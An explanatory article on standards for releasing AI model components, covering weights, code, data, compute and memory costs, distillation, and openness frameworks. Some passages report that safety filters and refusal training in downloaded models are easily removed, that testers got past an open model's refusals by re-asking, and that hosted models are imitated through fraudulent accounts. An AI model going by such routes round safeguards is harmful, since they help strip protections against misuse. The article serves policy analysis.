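# Standards for sharing AI models safely without undermining open source

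## What a model-sharing standard is for

A model-sharing standard sets out which parts of an AI model a developer may distribute, to whom, after what checks and on what terms. Nobody has yet written one that the whole industry follows, so developers choose for themselves. By 2023, DeepMind had kept its Chinchilla language model private, OpenAI had let people use GPT-4 only on computers that OpenAI controlled, and Meta had put Llama 2 up for download. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to write common rules together. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other people adapt to their own tasks.) The rules were meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving room for the sharing practices that programmers have built up over decades.

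### The parts of a model

The "model" a developer has at the end of training is a collection of separate files.

The *architecture* is code that defines the model's layers, the connections between them, and the kinds of input it takes and output it gives. It does nothing useful until developers train the model to set the numbers in it, called *weights*. The *training code* runs examples from the *training data* through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. For a large language model, the data runs to trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer saves the weights when training stops, and the *inference code* loads them into the architecture and runs the finished model on whatever a user types. The *documentation* includes material such as a model card, which describes the model's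 purpose and test results, or a data sheet, which describes where the training data came from.

In their appendix, Seger and colleagues group the components of an AI model under ten headings. The entries include weights saved partway through training, the code that cleans the data, and the instructions given to the people who rate the model's answers. One heading is "tacit knowledge", meaning what engineers know about training but have never written down. A developer can publish or withhold nearly everything else on the list separately.

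The weights get most of the attention because they are the product of expensive training. Seger and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a leading model in 2023 cost $10–100 million. The resulting weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

### Hosted access and download

With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers. People use it through a website, or their software sends it requests through a programming interface (an API), but they never receive the weights. With a download, people copy the weights and run the model on a machine they own or rent. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Some arrangements fall in between, such as gated download, where the developer gives the weights only to people it has approved or who have accepted its terms.

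The difference between hosted models and downloaded copies is clearest in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples to change its weights and behaviour. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives the example of teaching a model a language or cultural setting that its original data left out. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and in its 2024 report NTIA expected that gap to keep growing. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service and can inspect the examples customers send, whereas someone with a downloaded copy can fine-tune it unobserved. People can also modify a downloaded model without new data by storing its weights less precisely to shrink it, cutting parts out, or merging it with other models.

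### Why software's rules do not carry over

The term "open source" comes from software, where it has a settled meaning. Since 1998, a licence has had to meet ten criteria to count as open source, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works, and no discrimination against any group or field of use. This works because source code is one object, and whoever has it can read the program, change it and build a new version.

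An AI model has no single file that serves the role source code does for ordinary software. The inference code and the training code are both source code, and a developer can publish either without the other. The weights, which determine most of what the model does, are not source code in any ordinary sense, because no one wrote them and a programmer can't read them like a program.

Developers have used the word "open" for very different releases. Meta published the code for its first LLaMA model but gave the weights only to researchers it approved. It offered the weights for Llama 2 too, but under a licence that restricts commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids using the model's output to train other language models. Meta called Llama 2 open source, which the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition of open-source software, called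 misleading. GPT-J, an earlier language model, was released with its code, weights, data and documentation. The Initiative has since published a definition for AI, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still records disagreement over which components a developer must release and whether any restrictions on use are acceptable.

### What there is to protect

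The practices at stake are fairly ordinary. People run models on their own machines, inspect and adapt them, share the results, and build on what others have shared.

Running a model locally matters to a hospital or a bank that cannot send its records to an outside company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a provider can alter or retire a hosted model but not a copy that a user has downloaded. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points to firms and researchers who want to train a model for a particular task while keeping their data on systems they control.

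Many people do these things. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open-weight models, held more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* reports that open-weight models made up over half of the foundation models on the market that spring. Their economic benefit is much harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI specifically and had to argue by analogy from open-source software, so any figure is close to a guess.

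### Why release needs rules

A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back. Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Weights from a restricted release can also spread. About a week after Meta began giving the first LLaMA to selected researchers, its weights were on the open internet. NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal order to take them down could be enforced. Such an order may slow a model's spread, but it would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

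Downloaded weights also don't include hosted safeguards. A provider can screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts, but it does all of this on its own computers. Including a filter in the download does not help much. Seger and colleagues report that anyone could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of inference code. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. The weights retain that training, but according to AISI, people who hold them can often undo it easily.

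A provider that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it once for everybody, but after a model has been downloaded, the fix reaches only the people who install it. Ordinary software already has this problem, since downstream developers often skip updates even when the licence requires them. Seger and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for models because users can have a reason to refuse the update. A software patch usually makes the program better for its user, while a safety patch for a model often removes a capability. Someone who wants that capability, such as a person making nude art with an image generator in their example, has a good reason to keep the old version, and a malicious user has a stronger one.

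Supporters of open release have a serious counterargument from software, where publishing the code has tended to help defenders more than attackers. Many people look for flaws, and a patch usually fixes a flaw completely. Seger and colleagues accept this for software but doubt it for highly capable models, because researchers often cannot tell where inside a model a fault comes from and their fixes tend to be partial. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative and expect the balance to differ from model to model, which seems right.

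Hosted access isn't safe in itself either. NTIA points out that people bypass closed models' safeguards with clever prompts, and sometimes remove the safeguards by fine-tuning through an API. This is why much of the argument over release is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what available models and other technology already pose.

### How far behind open-weight models are

How much a model-sharing standard matters depends on which models people can download. In 2023, Seger and colleagues were worried about future models, and said explicitly that they were not calling any existing model too risky to release.

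AISI's July 2026 analysis measures how much has changed since then, at least for cyberattacks. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between release dates. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could manage to those that need an expert. In the other, models had to break into simulated networks and work their way through them unaided. AISI's example is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

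On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but safeguards barely hindered the testers, who just asked again. A full-length run on the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either Opus model.

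The estimate is less certain than its range suggests. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has few of them and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. The testers also did not try hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller. The estimate covers only cyber skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate at the upper end of the same range.

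In July, AISI also left open whether open-weight models would follow the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in April. They have since done so. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot matches, on three new simulated networks, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. Moonshot made the weights public in November, and defenders have the few months between such releases to prepare. AISI concludes that this gap has roughly held, while the level of skill that anyone can download has risen.

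### The 2023 recommendation

Seger and colleagues called for a model-sharing standard in the fourth of their five recommendations. The others are for developers and governments to accept that some models will be too risky to open-source at first, to assess risks before release, to consider narrower forms of access, and to back all this with government oversight. The standard should "support safe model distribution and protect open-source practices and benefits". Seger and colleagues thought it could do both only if it was fine-grained, meaning based on careful research into what people can use, reproduce and modify once they have a given combination of components.

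A coarse rule would fail. If it forbade "open-sourcing" any model above some level of capability, a laboratory could not publish its training code and documentation, even if it kept the weights. Blocking that release would add little safety, because the code and documentation give little immediate help to anyone without millions to spend on training. A rule that exempted everything "open source" would sacrifice safety for little gain in openness, since a developer could publish the weights of a model that is very good at breaking into networks, provided the licence had the right wording.

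Seger and colleagues called their appendix only a start on the research, and wanted open-source communities to be central to the rest. They named several bodies that could write the standard, though none was an obvious fit. The US standards agency NIST and the international bodies ISO and IEC had published AI standards, but had apparently not addressed the open release of foundation models. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, had a working group on foundation models and had earlier written guidelines for publishing research. The Open Source Initiative was working on its definition of open-source AI. The Frontier Model Forum, set up by Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had the industry expertise, but its members had mostly kept their best models closed.

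Two years later, Özcan and colleagues still found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights. They wrote that one company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another published its equivalent after hardly any testing. Agreement is harder because most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. Hedlin thinks the United States and China would agree on common rules more easily if both had leading open-weight models subject to them.

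Developers have not converged on a common practice on their own either. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to testing suited to open-weight models and checked them against 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

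## What each component lets people do

A fine-grained standard has to start from what recipients can do when a developer releases only some of a model's files. It helps to distinguish three abilities. *Use* means running the finished model on inputs of one's own choosing. *Modification* means changing the finished model, usually by fine-tuning it. *Reproduction* means training an equally capable model from scratch.

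Reproduction is the hardest ability to define. Someone can copy a weight file without being able to train the model, and the file doesn't show what went into the training. A second training run normally produces different weights, though Seger and colleagues point out that these may perform just as well or better. One cause is that thousands of chips add up long columns of numbers in an order that can vary between runs. Each order rounds a little differently, and the differences compound. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's software removes this variation, so that the same computation gives the same bits every time. Outsiders would still need the training data to repeat the run, and NVIDIA's catalogue entry for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists the way DeepSeek collected that data as undisclosed. For a sharing standard, equal ability is a more useful test of reproduction than identical weights,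 because a model's benefits and dangers come from what it can do.

### The component table

The appendix to Seger and colleagues' paper briefly describes what access to each component of a model allows. The table below splits those descriptions by power and adds hosted access, which involves no file and has no row in the appendix. Cells marked "Measured" are backed by a published figure or a documented working case, and cells marked "Judgement" are based on expert opinion or inference.

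| What the developer shares | Use | Modification | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Not until someone works out the architecture (judgement) | Not until someone works out the architecture (judgement) | No; the file holds the result of training, not the method (judgement) |
| Weights with architecture | Yes, with enough memory (measured) | Yes, for a tiny fraction of the original computing (measured) | Not by retraining, though the model can serve as a teacher for another (measured) |
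| Code without weights | No (by definition) | Of the code only (by definition) | Only with data and a very large computing budget (judgement) |
| Training data with training code | Not until someone trains a model (by definition) | By changing the recipe and training again (judgement) | Yes, to roughly equal ability, with the computing budget and some know-how (judgement) |
| Intermediate checkpoints with architecture | Yes, as a less finished model (measured) | Yes, from an earlier point in training (measured) | Only of the training that came after the checkpoint (judgement) |
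| Hyperparameters | No (by definition) | Slightly easier fine-tuning (judgement) | Cheaper training (measured on small models) |
| Hosted access only | Yes, on the provider's terms (measured) | Only if the provider sells fine-tuning (by definition) | Partial imitation through distillation (scale measured, effect a judgement) |

### From a weight file to a running model

Trained weights alone let people do very little. A weight file is a very long list of numbers, and the architecture specifies which numbers multiply which. The appendix entry for weights begins "Alone, nothing", which slightly overstates the problem. The usual file formats label each block of numbers and record its dimensions, so an engineer can infer how many layers there are and how wide they are. Other choices can't be inferred this way. For example, DeepSeek-V4 uses a new formula to score which parts of the network should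 handle a token, and the old formula would work with weights of exactly the same shape. An engineer with only the weights would have to guess the formula and check whether the model produced sensible text.

Developers who publish weights nearly always also publish a configuration file that describes the architecture. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes the layout of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from Moonshot, from its configuration file. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use one method to relate the words of a text to one another and 24 use another.

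Withholding the inference code does little to stop people from running a model. The architecture already specifies the steps of the computation, such as multiplying the input by a block of weights, applying a function, and passing the result to the next layer. Inference code only carries out these steps, and any program that does the same arithmetic will run the same model. Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that other developers could easily write such code, or have ChatGPT write it, and that it need not match the original. Much of this code is now written in advance. NVIDIA reports that two independent programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, had recipes for DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release.

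People can run a model on unusual hardware even when the existing code doesn't suit it, but this takes more engineering work. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers ran the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model on four older AMD cards. They had to correct the model's output as well as improve its speed, and they reached about 89 tokens per second for a single user and over 1,300 in total across 64 simultaneous requests.

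Coding agents, which are models that write and test programs with little supervision, further reduce the work of writing inference code. The study notes *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, list the code that Moonshot published alongside the model's weights and report that the model itself wrote two of the repositories. Moonshot labels both as demonstrations rather than products, so they are modest evidence. But inference code is much easier to write than most of what these agents now produce, and a standard should give a developer no credit for withholding it.

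A model left out of a release is harder to replace than missing code because it has to be trained. Seger and colleagues give the example of CICERO, a Meta system that combines a language model with a separate model for strategic reasoning. A standard therefore needs to address whether the released weights are all the weights that the system uses.

### How much computing modification takes

The appendix credits anyone who has weights and architecture with the ability to run or fine-tune the model at "very low computing costs". A rule of thumb lets us check this. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is about

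6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (individual weights) that the model applies to each token and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Training must then work backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more. Running a finished model needs only the forward part, about 2 × N operations per token.

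N, the number of parameters active for each token, is often much smaller than the model's total number of parameters. Most of the largest open-weight models are "mixtures of experts", in which a layer contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion, about 3%, are active for any one token.

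DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. Suppose someone else then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels.

- Pre-training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 49 billion × 10 million ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

The fine-tuning takes about 3.3 million times less compute than the full training run. The model's size cancels out, so the ratio is 33 trillion training tokens divided by 10 million fine-tuning tokens. For the earlier DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the full run takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule, and the same fine-tuning takes about 1.5 million times less.

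These numbers can be converted into time on real hardware. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train a model on 20 trillion tokens within three months, using 480 NVIDIA B200 chips. The model has 12 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and each chip must sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the same 480 chips would need about 20 months to pre-train V4-Pro. The fine-tuning would take the equivalent of about two hours on one chip, although V4-Pro is too large to fit on one.

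The rule underestimates how much compute developers use. It leaves out the extra arithmetic that very long texts require, failed and exploratory runs, and the post-training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The figure of 10 million tokens is also only a convenient choice, and modifying a model can take much more training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, and it scores 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding tasks, up from about 56%. Outsiders can also work at this scale. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers further training of every weight in the DeepSeek-V4 models on a large cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips.

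### How much memory a model takes

Memory needs, by contrast, depend on the *total* number of parameters, because the router may send the next token to any expert and a computer needs the whole model in memory to run it at full speed. Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. *MELINOE* (2026), a paper on running mixture-of-experts models in less memory, uses the two-byte figure to put Mixtral 8x7B at 93.4 gigabytes.

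Published model files follow this rule. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models that a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released with nearly everything used to make them. The largest has 379.2 billion parameters, and its 16-bit weights occupy 758 gigabytes, as expected at two bytes per parameter. The table below applies the same calculation to other models and precisions.

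| Model | Total parameters | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 7B | 9.0 billion | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 284 GB | 142 GB |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 billion | 758 GB | 379 GB | 190 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The "7B" in the first row excludes the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The figures cover only the weights. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and longer text requires more.

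Storing weights in fewer bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but developers can limit the loss by training the model to cope with the lower precision. According to the model card for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI post-trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and published it in that form, so 1.4 terabytes is its size after compression. Someone who can't fit that much could round the weights again, but the answers would probably be worse.

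The 2023 guide is most out of date here. According to its appendix, "any actor" can run or fine-tune the model. That is still true of small models, since an ordinary laptop has room for K2-Horizon 7B at 4-bit precision, but not of Kimi K3. Dell's page for Kimi K3 lists one compatible Dell machine, a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips. When Seger and colleagues wrote that weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, people who could carry a model away could often run it too. Kimi K3 is more than five times that size and would still fit on a portable drive, but few people who could carry it away own a machine that can run it.

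Fine-tuning the largest models is harder still. With the widely used Adam method, training every weight takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 26 terabytes for V4-Pro, because the computer has to hold corrections and running averages as well as the weights themselves. A common workaround is to freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, called an adapter, but the frozen weights still have to be held in memory. The appendix is right that modification takes relatively little computation, but it can take a very large amount of memory.

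Most people who want to use a model of this size will rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts it. The host could screen requests as the original developer would, but having the weights doesn't oblige it to. A standard that lists "use" or "modification" as something a release allows should state how much memory it assumes, because that determines whether a student, a hospital or only a firm with a data centre can do it.

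### What it takes to train the model again

Code released without weights can save a good deal of labour, but it doesn't give anyone a working model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, distinguishes several kinds of code. Data-processing code filters the text and removes duplicates, pre-training code sets out the training cycles, fine-tuning code adapts the resulting model to a particular field, and distributed-computing libraries spread the work over many chips. None of these includes data or computing time, the two most expensive ingredients. Seger and colleagues' appendix lists end-to-end training among the uses of training code, but this is possible only for someone who can supply both.

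Data and code together come closest to letting people reproduce a model's training. The K2-Horizon team published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs. For the later stages of training, however, recipients have to generate the data themselves using programs the team provides. Those programs would not necessarily produce the same text twice, so even a faithful rerun would diverge from the original at that point, if not before.

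There is some evidence that the recipe is reliable. The team trained four of the six models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters in nominal size, on the same 22 trillion tokens, using a common rule to adjust the settings to each model's size. After rescaling, the models' training error curves were nearly identical. But the team ran its own recipe on its own systems. A rerun by an independent team would be much better evidence, and until then the "yes" in the table remains a judgement.

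*Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) found that open-weight releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA often omit the training data, training schedule and hyperparameters.

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose rather than train, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the weights. Finding good ones means training many trial models. Someone who receives the final values can skip that search and, according to the appendix, get a better model for the same computing budget. Even one setting can make a large difference. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, changed how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero as a run goes on. A model with 932 million parameters then reached the same error in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30% fewer, and the change takes a few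 lines of code. Apte tested nothing larger, so the saving may not carry over to models a thousand times the size. If it did, 30% of V4-Pro's pre-training would be about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the largest K2-Horizon model took to pre-train (about 2.1 × 10²⁴). Settings that look like harmless documentation can be worth millions of dollars to a competent laboratory, though they are useless to anyone without chips.

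An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Anyone who also has the architecture can run or fine-tune it like any other weights, though the model will be less finished. Checkpoints also let people redo part of the training without repeating the rest. K2-Horizon comes with 380 of them. Its largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text, so someone who starts from the checkpoint between those stages can replace the second with their own, using about an eighth as many tokens as the first. The choice of checkpoint can also affect the results. For two of its smaller models, the team got better coding results by starting from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics than from the general-purpose one. A release that includes early checkpoints may also include weights from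 before any safety training, so an assessment of the final model alone would not cover everything in the download.

Training has become cheaper since 2023, which makes all these components more valuable to more people. Seger and colleagues could already cite a steep fall. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by their sources, and an equally powerful model would in theory have cost $450,000 by September 2022. Moonshot credits the design of Kimi K3 with about 2.5 times the efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. In 2023 the only actors who could realistically train a leading model, in Seger and colleagues' view, were large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups. A university institute has since trained K2-Horizon, which performs at or near the level of strong open-weight models of its size on coding and agent tasks. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a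 model from the Korean government's "sovereign AI" project, with a budget of 512 B200 chips for about 70 days. (A.X K2, Kimi K2 and K2-Horizon have nothing in common but the label.)

More organisations can now turn data and code into a capable model, but doing so still takes hundreds of expensive chips. Publishing code and data without weights therefore changes very little for an individual but quite a lot for a mid-sized laboratory or a government. The appendix refers to "actors" in general and doesn't distinguish between the two.

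### What engineers never write down

Seger and colleagues call engineers' tacit knowledge "often very helpful (and sometimes necessary)" for training advanced models. Examples are hard to find because this knowledge is usually unwritten, but the K2-Horizon team wrote down more of it than most, and its report gives an idea of what other reports usually leave out.

The team had a recipe for improving mathematical ability by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training favours the ones that work. The recipe failed on a late checkpoint of the smallest model because the model's answers lost their variety, leaving few differences for training to act on. The team solved this by alternating mathematics with coding. Other small models began repeating themselves after long training and needed an extra stage to correct it. DeepSeek had a similar problem with a published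 technique for connecting the layers of a network. The technique often made training unstable when many layers were stacked, so DeepSeek had to devise a constrained version for V4. A reader who had only the first recipe or the original technique would have got a bad model even after following it correctly.

This kind of know-how matters much more for reproducing a model than for modifying one, because a failed run wastes more time and computing power. Seger and colleagues estimate that a graduate-level course in machine learning is enough for fine-tuning, although experience helps when a run goes wrong. Someone whose two-hour fine-tuning run fails can change something and try again that evening, whereas a pre-training run that fails after two months has tied up several hundred chips for that whole time.

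Coding agents may be lowering this barrier too, but the evidence is weaker than for inference code. PostTrainBench measures how well agents can fine-tune small models by themselves, and Moonshot's model card reports scores of 36.6 for Kimi K3 and 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In one of Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro trained a controller for a simulated human body. When adjusting the reward failed to fix the arm movements, the model ran separate experiments on the simulator to investigate. Experienced engineers troubleshoot in this way, but this problem was very small. It is less clear whether agents can do the same for a pre-training run that occupies a whole data centre, and the companies best placed to find out have little reason to publish the result.

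### How hosted access permits imitation

People can use the answers from a hosted model as training data, even though the service doesn't release the model's files. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, someone sends the teacher many prompts, saves the replies and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

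The student learns more if it can also see what the teacher nearly said. Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and the finished text shows only the one it picked. DeepSeek made use of the full set when it combined several specialist models of its own into V4. The student writes an answer, and at each position training reduces the quantity

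Σ S(v) × log [S(v) / T(v)]

where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that student and teacher give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two agree completely. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can calculate every T(v). Hosted services typically return the text and at most a few of the probabilities, so an open-weight model makes a better teacher than a hosted one of equal ability.

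Imitation through hosted access still happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their strategy, which the agencies said saved the companies a lot of time and money.

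Distillation would be attractive because it takes far less compute than pre-training. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, and a single company used all of them to fine-tune a model the size of V4-Pro, the 6 × N × D rule gives a total of about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the model's pre-training. But the company must already have a pre-trained model to fine-tune. Distillation can pass on skills that show up in answers, such as how to plan a long coding task, but it is a poor way to acquire broad knowledge because the student model is trained only on what somebody thought to ask about.

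Outsiders can't easily establish how much of a rival's ability comes from distillation. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Copying, independent research and money all affect that gap, and the index can't separate their effects. The agencies may be right about the savings, but counts of exchanges don't establish that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, given that DeepSeek also did its own pre-training of V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

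Providers can make imitation harder. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. How much imitation hosted access permits therefore depends on how well the provider polices its accounts and on what the service returns. The US agencies list extracting a model's step-by-step reasoning among the more advanced tactics, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. A standard that covers each of a model's files separately should do the same for these outputs, specifying whether a hosted service returns only answers or also the reasoning and token probabilities behind them.

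## Grading how open a release is

Hospitals choosing a model and officials writing rules often prefer one word for a release to a table of its parts. Many developers call their releases "open source", whether or not the term fits. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) describes "open-washing", in which developers promote a model as open source but attach their own licence that limits what people may do with it. The false label can also be added later, when someone fine-tunes a model that has a restrictive licence and publishes the result under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. White and colleagues argue that the original restrictions still apply, so a company that trusts the new label could break a licence it has never read.

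White and colleagues blame some of the confusion about open releases on the word "open", which people use both for how much a developer has released and for what recipients may legally do with it. They use "completeness" for the amount released and "openness" for the legal terms. A developer can publish every file but forbid commercial use, or publish only the weights and allow any use.

The Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes by how open they are, while the Open Source AI Definition sets criteria that a release either meets or doesn't.

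### The Model Openness Framework

LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's branch for AI projects, turned White and colleagues' paper into a set of requirements, *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). The specification lists 17 components, classifies each as code, data or documentation, and names suitable licences for each type. Here, an open licence means one that lets people use, study, modify and redistribute the component for any purpose.

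Code needs a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved. The preferred licence for documentation is CC-BY-4.0, which permits any reuse that gives credit. Weights count as data, so the preferred licence for them is CDLA-Permissive-2.0, which was written for data. LF AI & Data accepts software licences such as Apache 2.0 for weights but considers them "not well suited".

| Class | Components it adds | What recipients can do, according to LF AI & Data |
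|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card; sample outputs are optional | Use, modify and redistribute the model, fine-tune it, build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Training and testing code, inference code, evaluation code, evaluation data, supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training process, check benchmark results, make the model run faster |
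| I, Open Science Model | Research paper, datasets, data-preprocessing code, intermediate checkpoints with logs; metadata is optional | Audit the model from end to end, train a similar one, explore the data |

A grader starts at Class III, checks that every required component is there under an acceptable licence, and then moves up. A single missing component stops a release from moving up, so one with all its training data but no evaluation code would stay at Class III.

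Class I, the framework's top class, requires the training datasets, but they can be under any licence or none. The developer may link to copies elsewhere online as long as it also publishes its preprocessing code. If the data needed an open licence, hardly any model trained on web text could reach Class I, because its developer doesn't own the text. A model card, by contrast, needs an open licence even at Class III.

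Participants in the 2024 Columbia Convening preferred to describe openness rather than rank it, and they covered the system around a model as well as the model. Including the system is useful for a sharing standard because hosted safeguards belong to the system and are not among the framework's 17 components.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published its definition in October 2024, after two years of drafting, and its website still carried version 1.0 in July 2026. Under the definition, the Open Source Initiative calls an AI system open source if people are free to do four things:

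- use it for any purpose without asking permission
- study how it works
- modify it for any purpose
- share it, with or without changes

These freedoms are of little use to someone who receives a file they can't work with. For software, the Initiative has therefore always required the "preferred form" for making modifications, which is source code rather than the unreadable file a computer runs. For machine learning, the preferred form consists of the weights, all the code used to process the data and to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Data information includes a full description of the training data, covering where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, as well as lists of all the data that others can download or buy. A developer who calls a release "open source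 weights" must still supply the same code and data information.

The two schemes overlap, but neither contains the other. A Class II release can fail the Definition, because the framework requires preprocessing code only for Class I. A release can also pass the Definition without reaching even Class III, since the Definition doesn't require a model card or evaluation results. The Open Source Initiative took the checklist in a draft of the Definition from the Model Openness Framework, but made model cards, evaluation results and training datasets optional.

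In a post for LF AI & Data, its general manager, Ibrahim Haddad, defined an "open source AI model" as one that comes with its architecture, its weights and information about its data, all under open licences. His definition leaves out training code, so a model could meet it and still fail the Initiative's.

OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends the yes-or-no approach, arguing that open source has always worked this way and that blurring the line would disrupt innovation. A clear line saves users from studying every licence, but it is too coarse for a sharing standard because it gives the same "no" to a hosted chatbot and to a release that lacks only its preprocessing code.

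During drafting, volunteers tried the Definition on real models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The Initiative doesn't treat these results as certificates. It reviews only legal documents, not individual AI systems, so developers and users have to apply the Definition themselves.

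### The dispute over training data

A developer can satisfy the Definition without publishing all of its training data. The relationship between data and weights drew the most comment during drafting, and it is still what critics of the Definition object to most.

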